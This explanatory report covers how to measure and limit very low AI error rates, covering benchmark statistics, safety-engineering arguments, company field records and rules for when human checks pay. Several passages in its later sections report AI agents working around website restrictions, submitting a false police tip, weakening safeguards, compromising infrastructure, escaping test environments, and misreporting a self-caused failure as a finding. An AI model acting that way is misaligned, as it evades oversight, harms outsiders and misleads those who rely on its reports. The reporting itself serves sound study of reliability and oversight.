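If a system fails on a share p of tasks and its failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a success rate of 99.999% ("five nines") therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 470,000 trials.

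Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than putting a limit on it. The standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for rare failures

n ≈ p/(standard error)²

In an example from Kim and colleagues, measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes 10 million runs, about 100 of which would fail.

| Accuracy | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Trials to measure the failure rate with a 10% standard error |
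|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 million |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10 million |

A system also has to be much better than its target to pass such a test reliably. If it fails on average once in 100,000 tasks, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. Even a system that averages one failure in a million tasks has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test. Probabilities like these are one reason METR does not publish a 99% time horizon.

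Repeated runs of the same questions can't replace new questions. Suppose a model always fails on the same 0.1% of requests and answers the rest correctly. A random set of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of including none of the requests it fails on, and running that set 300 times would then produce 300,000 correct answers from a model that is only 99.9% accurate. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, therefore recommends grouping repeated runs by question when calculating the margin of error. The method also requires the questions to be a random sample of the requests the model will receive.

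### Flawed questions and false floors

Suppose a share m of a benchmark's questions have a flawed answer key, and every answer to them counts as wrong. If the model's real error rate is e, the measured rate is

m + (1 − m)·e

With m = 2%, cutting the real error rate from 10% to 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% lowers the measured rate from 11.8% to 3.0%, 2.1% and 2.0%. Anyone fitting a curve to the measured rates would find a floor at 2%.

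In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws in samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One maths problem, for example, began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. They called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks".

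Cleaning removed 27 of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, and cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, it removed 26 of 300 questions and cut average errors from 10.1 to 5.2. About three quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP and half of those on GSM8K therefore came from flawed questions.

The rest were real errors, and some followed a pattern. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. A developer who blamed the last few per cent of errors on bad questions would have missed this pattern.

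The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The best of them, OpenAI's o1 at high effort, made two errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions and none on the 273 from SVAMP. Vendrow and colleagues treat a perfect score as a pass. But by the rule of three, 273 correct answers without an error only show that the error rate is below about 1.1%, which is not quite enough to establish 99% accuracy.

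Their cleaning method also misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the key. Human checkers also make mistakes. Another team had independently relabelled 100 of the same questions, and the two versions differed on one, where that team's expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When error rates are very low, testers can recheck every apparent failure by hand because there will be few of them. This finds correct answers that were marked wrong, but not cases where the model and the key make the same mistake.

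### Searching for failures

A program that generates maths problems can also calculate the answers, which avoids most labelling errors. Kim and colleagues used such problems to measure low failure rates with fewer runs. They took advantage of their finding, described in the first section, that a few input values cause most of a model's failures. Their technique, the cross-entropy method, is a standard way to estimate the chance of rare events:

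1. Fill each slot in a problem template, such as a name or a number, with a random value. At first, every value is equally likely.
2. Run the model several times on each problem, take a majority vote, and record the failures.
3. Make the values that appear in failures more likely. Each update moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the pattern seen in the failures.
4. After ten rounds, mix in some problems from the original distribution so that the test still covers other inputs.
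5. Test the model on the new mixture, and give each failure less weight if the mixture makes that problem more common than it originally was.

The last step estimates the failure rate on the original problems. Suppose 1% of problems contain a troublesome value, and the model fails on 5% of those and no others. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, so 10,000 random problems would produce about five failures. If the search raises the share of troublesome problems to 50%, the same number of runs produces about 250 failures. Each counts as 1/50 of a failure, because troublesome problems are now 50 times as common. The estimate is still 0.05%, and random testing would need about 50 times as many runs to be as precise.

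The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on problems about harvesting fruit. After a majority vote over 16 answers, nearly all of that model's failures involved one product, 35 × 43, which appears in one of every 540 problems. Most savings were factors of 1 to 17, and in a few cases the search was no better than random testing. The search works best when failures are concentrated, as they are after a majority vote.

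The search also has to find a failure before it can learn anything. If a model fails once in 100,000 problems, ten rounds of 1,000 problems have about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate it estimates is 0.017%, between three and four nines. For several combinations of model and template, the paper reports no failures in a million trials and gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, with 99% confidence. Those trials reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh runs.

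Precise estimates can show whether errors are levelling off. The table gives failure rates after votes of different sizes.

| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 0.87% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fruit harvest | 0.44% | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sugar and water | 0.30% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

On the sugar problems, Qwen's failures fell about fourfold with each doubling of the votes. On the harvest problems, Gemini's failures fell almost sevenfold at first and then by only a quarter. Gemini still got about half the problems containing 35 × 43 wrong after 16 votes, which is why more voting helped so little. A benchmark of 1,000 questions could not have shown the difference between the two curves, because at eight votes each model would have failed about one question.

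Models with practically the same accuracy also had different failure rates. On a template about fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three would most likely score 100% on a test of several hundred such problems. On a template about dice, however, gpt-oss-20b did worse than Gemini, failing on 2.6% of problems compared with 0.3%. A failure rate measured on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to the rate on other kinds, even within school maths.

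### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

If problems have a natural order of size, a tester can check all of them up to some limit instead of taking a sample. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines the zero-error horizon as the largest n for which a model solves every problem of size n or less. The prompt stays fixed, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so the results don't vary randomly.

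GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 126 for multiplication. It got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. For strings of up to four zeros and ones, it could tell whether the number of ones was even, but it failed on 11000. It also said a string of 11 brackets was balanced, which is impossible with an odd number of brackets. In these tests, it had to give only the answer and had no tools. The web version often got the brackets wrong even when it reasoned first.

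The horizon can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. But the horizon is unstable, since a single mistake on a small problem can cut it from 100 to 9. A 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording of the prompt. Sato recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest result when safety matters.

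Within the horizon, the test leaves no sampling error for that exact prompt, because it covers every case. If one of the 15,876 products were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 6% chance of including it. But exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical: there are about two million strings of zeros and ones with up to 20 digits. Most office tasks also have no natural order of size.

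### Forecasting from near misses

A small test can also provide more information if it measures how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful response, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. A request with a 1% chance of producing one passes a single-run test 99% of the time, but the estimated probability shows the risk even when the request passes.

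They then predicted how high the probability would be for the worst request in a much larger set. If p is the probability for the worst of n requests, their method assumes that

−ln p = c·n^(−d)

It estimates c and d from the ten highest probabilities in the small test. Suppose the threshold for the top 1% of requests is a probability of 0.1%, and the threshold for the top 0.1% is 1%. Moving from the first threshold to the second multiplies −ln p by 2/3. If each further tenfold step does the same, the worst of 10,000 requests has a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

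The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

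These experiments concerned harmful behaviour, but the same calculation could also apply to wrong answers. It relies on the worst requests in a large deployment following the trend found in the small test. Failures with a specific trigger may not follow that trend. For example, gpt-oss-20b often gets the fraction 2/7 wrong, but a small test with no 2/7 problems might not reveal this.

### The argument from safety engineering

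Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone can't establish the reliability that life-critical systems need. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure.

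They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 1.3 years. They consider such cases unusual for flight software, but many uses of language models are like this. A company can run thousands of test tasks in parallel, so 300,000 runs are practical for many short tasks.

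Butler and Finelli note that judging whether an output is correct can take much longer than producing it. If a person needs five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Demonstrating a one-in-a-billion failure rate would require 3 billion trials without a failure. Their argument is therefore decisive at the level aviation demands, but at five nines the difficulty depends mainly on whether a quick and accurate check exists.

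Voting among separately written programs does not avoid the problem. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If they all fail on the same inputs, the vote will fail once in a million runs, over 300,000 times as often. To rule this out, testers would have to measure joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they could not measure before. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The panels of language models described earlier had the same weakness.

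Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record justifies. For an observer with no other information, the chance of getting through a further period t without failure, after a clean period t₀, is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 300,000 tasks without an error, there is a 50% chance that the next 300,000 will also be error-free. The same record justifies 99% confidence only in about the next 3,000. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products, can raise these figures. But a short test can justify very high confidence only if the observer was almost that confident beforehand.

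They also found diminishing returns from fixing faults. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total running time grew 11.7-fold. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.5, and each extra nine would take about 80 times as much testing. Their explanation is that the faults that cause the most failures appear first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

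Neither paper denies that very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. They object to claiming such reliability before a long period of use. Safety standards partly reflect this objection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, SIL 4, but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult.

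### When an estimate stops applying

A measured error rate applies to the mix of inputs used in the test. In the juggling problems, 2/7 was one of 31 equally common fractions but accounted for about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures. Someone whose problems all used 2/7 would see about 25 times the average failure rate, and someone who never used it would see about a fifth of the average. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, and knew of no way to convert reliability in one setting into reliability in another.

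A model's measured error rate can also depend on how the questions are worded. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing models on many paraphrases of a question. The number of paraphrases needed for a reliable result varied with the model and the benchmark, so testers have no standard number to adopt.

Test evidence for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In ordinary engineering, evidence about an old design can carry over if the new one differs only slightly, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of similarity. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except a long run without failures. Retraining a language model can also change its answers to inputs unrelated to the intended improvement. To keep claiming five nines from tests alone, a company that updates its model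 every month would need about 300,000 error-free trials each month. If it had trained the model on the old failures, as Kim and colleagues suggest, it would also need new test problems, because success on the old ones could reflect memorisation.

All these estimates also assume that users do not search for failures. If one request in a million produces a harmful response, a person sending a million random requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Someone who studies the near misses, much as the cross-entropy method learns from failures, could need far fewer requests. Jones and colleagues did not test users who adapt in this way. Developers can search for failures themselves, but they may find cases too rare to matter in practice and miss others that an attacker would find another way.

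Honest users adapt too. When a system does well on simple requests, they start giving it harder ones, so its error rate can rise after release even if the model stays the same.

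## Records from systems in use

Some companies now publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. Unlike benchmark questions, these are tasks that somebody needed done. But the success rates depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over and what the company counts as success.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures. It estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task, measured by how long the work would take a person.

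| Estimated human time | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of tasks not completed without help fell from 77% to 54% for the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% for the longer ones. If these rates of decline continued, a tenfold reduction would take nearly four years for the shorter tasks and about four and a half for the longer ones.

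The share of tasks that agents did not complete unaided includes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, so it is not an error rate. In OpenAI's figures from the first part of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In October, agents completed 35% of these tasks unaided. If more than half of successes still involved an intervention, agents would have succeeded at more than 70% of the tasks, with or without help.

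Press coverage sometimes missed such distinctions. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of one kind of coding task, but OpenAI reported that they completed 25% without help. The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), omits that the figure covers only delegated tasks.

### How OpenAI judged success

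The first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes an earlier version of OpenAI's method. An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison uses an updated method, so some of these details may no longer apply.

Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the published success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can't judge 30 of them, and 32 of the other 70 succeed. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

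The classifier also makes mistakes. Like errors in a benchmark's answer key, they matter little when half the tasks fail, but they would hide changes in a very low error rate.

### How delegation affects the trend

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone. An invented example shows how such a change could double the completion rate without any improvement in the agents. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are easy, agents complete 23% overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the easy share rises to 72%, agents complete 46% overall.

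A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose agents' success rates then rise to 80% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and researchers respond by delegating more hard tasks, so that only 32% of delegated tasks are easy. The overall success rate stays at 46%.

OpenAI's September report suggests that delegated tasks were getting harder, since researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. That would make the real improvement larger than the published one. But the report describes all delegated work, and tasks within the two-to-four-hour group could have become harder or easier.

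The figures may also reflect some researchers more than others. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few users seemed comfortable running many agents but most used them more sparingly. If the heaviest users also delegate the most tasks, the success rates depend strongly on how well those users choose and explain tasks.

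### Differences between kinds of task

Between August 1 and October 18, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. An average over all research tasks would therefore be a poor estimate of either rate.

A task with a higher success rate is not necessarily safer to leave unchecked. Code that doesn't work often crashes or fails a test, so someone is likely to notice. If an agent misses a problem in a training run, the mistake may go unnoticed until the damage appears. Some of the 21% of monitoring tasks that agents did not complete unaided could therefore lead to more damage than a much larger number of failed coding tasks.

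### Code at Google

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI nevertheless wrote most of the code that runs the company's live services.

Both figures can be true because an agent can write every line of a change while a person adds one sentence of guidance about what the code should do. People may also step in to settle a question that the request left open, so the 88% is not an error rate. The other 12% of changes may still have been checked, because a reviewer can approve a change without contributing to it.

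### Staff work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results from October. The researchers graded each output against a list of requirements they would apply to a human employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

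Epoch counts that as failure. The work on every task would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it, and someone would still have to find and fix each mistake. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could automate the task.

A model can score very high on such a list of requirements and still leave many tasks needing correction, because small error rates compound across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that independently met each of 20 requirements 98% of the time would meet all 20 on only 67% of tasks.

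In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this error, and a reader who did not know how the experiment was set up might have missed it too.

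Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's designs, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

Epoch repeated the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

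These averages understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the group removed one task, making basic charts, after models learned to do it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that models master, the models will always appear to fail. But usually succeeding on the first try is well short of the reliability needed to publish charts without checking them.

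### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam argues that these company records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time to the length that benchmarks suggest. The benchmark lengths come from estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR time horizons.

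This method gives the leading model on September 1, 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The gap exists partly because the companies' staff did not always use the leading model. When Naam uses the same models for both figures, the ratios fall to the 33 and 41 given in the section on long tasks.

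OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The table shows METR's log-logistic curve fitted to the two groups of tasks in each month, treating them as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This fits his claim that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. It would also be bad news for unsupervised use, which depends on high success rates. But each curve passes through only two points, both success rates on tasks far longer than 16 minutes, so a modest error in either could change the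 80% horizon a lot.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to the objection that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly, and any error in converting index scores to hours carries over into the ratios. But such an error would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap by itself.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't test this well, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but the public version is heavily redacted. Naam criticises Anthropic for withholding the strongest evidence.

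A company's records include some impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to remove. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an effect that doesn't exist.

Impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 from the section on long tasks, the 80% horizon is almost nine times as long as the 94% horizon. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

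A company that wants to know whether an agent can work unchecked has to decide how to count tasks that can't be completed. If a bug can't be fixed, an agent that reports this has done its job, while one that invents a fix has made an error. A success rate that counts both as failures doesn't distinguish between them.

METR gives another reason why its horizons may not match real work. It measures a task's length by how long the task would take someone with little or no knowledge of the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced employee may do the same work much faster. If the newcomer takes four times as long, an agent with a two-hour horizon on METR's scale has a half-hour horizon when measured by the experienced employee's time.

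METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but have very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If that is right, a 33-fold gap is large but not surprising.

Training methods may widen the gap between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced much of the recent progress in coding and maths, where a program can check the result. Developers can't use it as easily when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When they lack a good automatic reward for training, they usually also lack a good automatic way to check the model's work in use.

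Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is right that an 80% benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of work that a company can delegate with 80% success. The records from OpenAI and Google suggest that the length a company can delegate at that rate is minutes rather than hours, and it would be shorter still at 99%. But the title overstates the problem, because METR's charts measure success on self-contained tasks, and Naam's evidence doesn't show that they measure it badly.

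### Prescription renewals in Utah

In most of the tasks above, a person can reject the output. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The plan was to stop having doctors approve each renewal. According to Politico's report on the launch, the pilot covered about 190 commonly prescribed drugs but excluded pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectable drugs.

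Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system could renew drugs in that class by itself, referring uncertain cases to a doctor. Reviewing each class separately is sensible because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well might still make mistakes with antidepressants.

A review of 250 cases can catch common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. By the rule of three from the previous section, 250 renewals without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, which would allow up to about 600 errors in 50,000 later renewals. If the system mishandled one patient in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual combination of drugs, a review of 250 cases would have a 78% chance of including no such patient.

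Doctronic's evidence at the launch had similar limits. The company reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, so they differed in four. With 500 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 1.8%. That rate is also not the system's error rate, because the doctor may be wrong, and both may make the same mistake. Treating an urgent complaint is also a different task from renewing a prescription.

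Renewing a prescription is probably easier than most medical decisions, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The main danger may be missing information, such as a new pregnancy or a drug from another doctor that the patient forgets to mention. Asking the patient or checking the pharmacy record might supply it.

### Actions on real websites

Agents can also affect the outside world in ways nobody planned. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

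In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* covered the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

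Similar errors can accumulate during the delay. If agents take 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong in a way that nobody notices for 60 days, about six such errors will have happened by the time someone discovers the first. Faster detection would limit the damage even if the agents' error rate stayed the same.

Working around a restriction also differs from a slip in arithmetic because an agent that tries to get past a blocked page may do so whenever it meets one. Running it again, or voting among several runs, therefore might not help. A limit outside the model, such as cutting off internet access, works even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

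An agent can also weaken the systems that are supposed to catch its errors. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report from October 20, reports that two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In July, OpenAI had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. Reliability calculations usually assume that a verifier's false-accept rate is fixed, but it may change if the agent can edit the verifier.

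California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Calculating an error rate from these incidents would require the total number of runs. Eighty escapes would be an alarming 8% of 1,000 runs, but less than 0.01% of a million. Even a low rate may be unacceptable for actions that affect outsiders, who never agreed to take part in a test.

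### What companies allow agents to do

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat about whether companies let agents change live systems without human approval. The share of respondents who allowed this or were preparing for it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The percentages leave out organisations that do not use autonomous agents.

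The 56% consists of 32% that already allowed such changes based on automated checks alone, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were building systems to allow them within a year. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members in July and August. Respondents chose to take part, so neither sample was random. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organisations that used autonomous agents. A random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a drop of 19 points if both samples were random and similar in size.

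The share of respondents who make final purchasing decisions rose from 44% to 53%, but this does not explain the drop in support, because support fell even more among those respondents, from 88% to 61%. The July and August groups may also have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month, which would be remarkably fast adoption. The survey is therefore better evidence of how cautious companies were in August than of whether they had become more cautious since July.

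Among respondents whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% said that, in the previous 12 months, at least one feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers could see. Respondents therefore had reason to be cautious, since passing a company's tests doesn't guarantee that a feature will work. But the figure doesn't show how often the tests miss a problem, because a company with one failure in a million tasks and a company with a failure every day would both answer yes.

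### Errors nobody noticed

Field records contain only the errors that people or automated checks detected. If a fifth of errors are detected and the recorded error rate is 0.1%, the real rate is 0.5%. The share detected probably varies by type of error. A crashed website is obvious, but a plausible wrong figure in a report may never be noticed.

The share of errors that people notice can fall as a system improves, because people check less carefully once they trust it. Suppose the true error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the share of errors noticed falls from 80% to 20%. The recorded error rate would then fall from 0.8% to 0.1%, an eightfold drop, although the true rate had only halved.

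A company can estimate how many errors went unnoticed by having two people check the same random sample separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second person found half of the errors the first person found, so if they work independently, the second person's 30 errors are probably about half of the total. The total is then about 60, and the two people together found 50 and missed about 10. If both overlook the same kinds of error, the true total is higher. Panels of similar models are less useful than they seem for the same reason.

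### Tasks nobody delegated

Records also leave out the work people kept for themselves. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well agents would plan research. The tasks people keep probably differ systematically from those they delegate. They may be harder, more harmful if done badly, or too difficult to explain to an agent.

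Suppose a department has 1,000 tasks a month and gives an agent the 300 that seem safest. The agent gets 99% of them right, so it makes three errors a month. If it would get only 80% of the other 700 right, giving it those too would add 140 errors a month. The department could not have predicted this from the agent's record on the first 300 tasks, however many months that record covered.

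## Deciding which tasks can go without a human check

Whether a person should check a model's work depends on its error rate, how much harm an error does, how much effort a check takes and how many errors the check catches. An error rate of 1% may be fine for labelling photographs but too high for paying suppliers.

### The break-even rule

Let e be the residual error rate, L the average loss from an error, c the cost of a check and h the share of errors that the check catches. Checking one output prevents an average loss of e·h·L, so a check pays if

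e·h·L > c

The break-even loss is the cost of an error above which a check pays for itself:

break-even loss = c/(e·h)

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 70% of errors. At a 1% error rate, checking an output saves money only if an error would cost more than $286, the break-even loss. At a 0.1% error rate, the break-even loss is $2,857. Each tenfold drop in the error rate raises the break-even loss tenfold, so tasks with more expensive errors can go unchecked.

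If the error rate levels off at 0.2%, the break-even loss never passes $1,429. The table starts from a 1% error rate and uses a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

| Compute multiplied by | Break-even loss, power law | Break-even loss, power law with a 0.2% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $286 | $286 |
| 100 | $2,857 | $1,020 |
| 10,000 | $28,571 | $1,374 |
| Any amount | No limit | $1,429 |

For a task whose errors cost $100 each, the shape of the curve doesn't matter, because a human check already costs more than it saves. If errors cost $5,000 each, the shape determines whether more compute can make the check unnecessary. Under a power law, about 300 times the compute does so, unless the error rate has a floor, in which case no amount is enough. Under exponential decline, each automatic check that independently misses a tenth of the remaining errors multiplies by ten the loss per error at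 which a human check breaks even.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a version of the rule for a single output. If p is the chance that the output is right and r is the chance that it is wrong after review, review pays when

p < 1 − r − c/L

In this example, r is 0.3% and a check again costs $2. If a wrong payment amount on an invoice costs $10,000, a person should review the amount unless it is at least 99.68% likely to be right. If a wrong item description costs $20, the description can go unreviewed when it is at least 89.7% likely to be right. So a single confidence threshold can't suit every field on the invoice.

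In both versions, the quality of a check is fixed, but people can usually catch more errors by checking for longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600. Checking then takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

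While the model's own error rate is above 0.85%, the best amount of checking always leaves 0.85% of outputs wrong. Each tenfold cut in the model's error rate within that range saves about 11.5 minutes of checking but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work. This could be one reason a company adopts a much better model and sees no improvement in the quality of its reviewed work, though the exact result depends on Lijo's formula for how people search.

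### When the average loss misleads

Suppose a system makes errors on 0.1% of tasks. Of every 1,000 errors, 999 cost $10 and one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,010, well below the break-even loss of $2,857, so checking is not worthwhile under the rule. A large insurer could accept this risk, but a small firm might not survive the $1 million error it should expect once in every million tasks.

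The average loss is also hard to estimate. There is about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 errors is expensive, and the firm would then estimate from its records that the average loss is $10.

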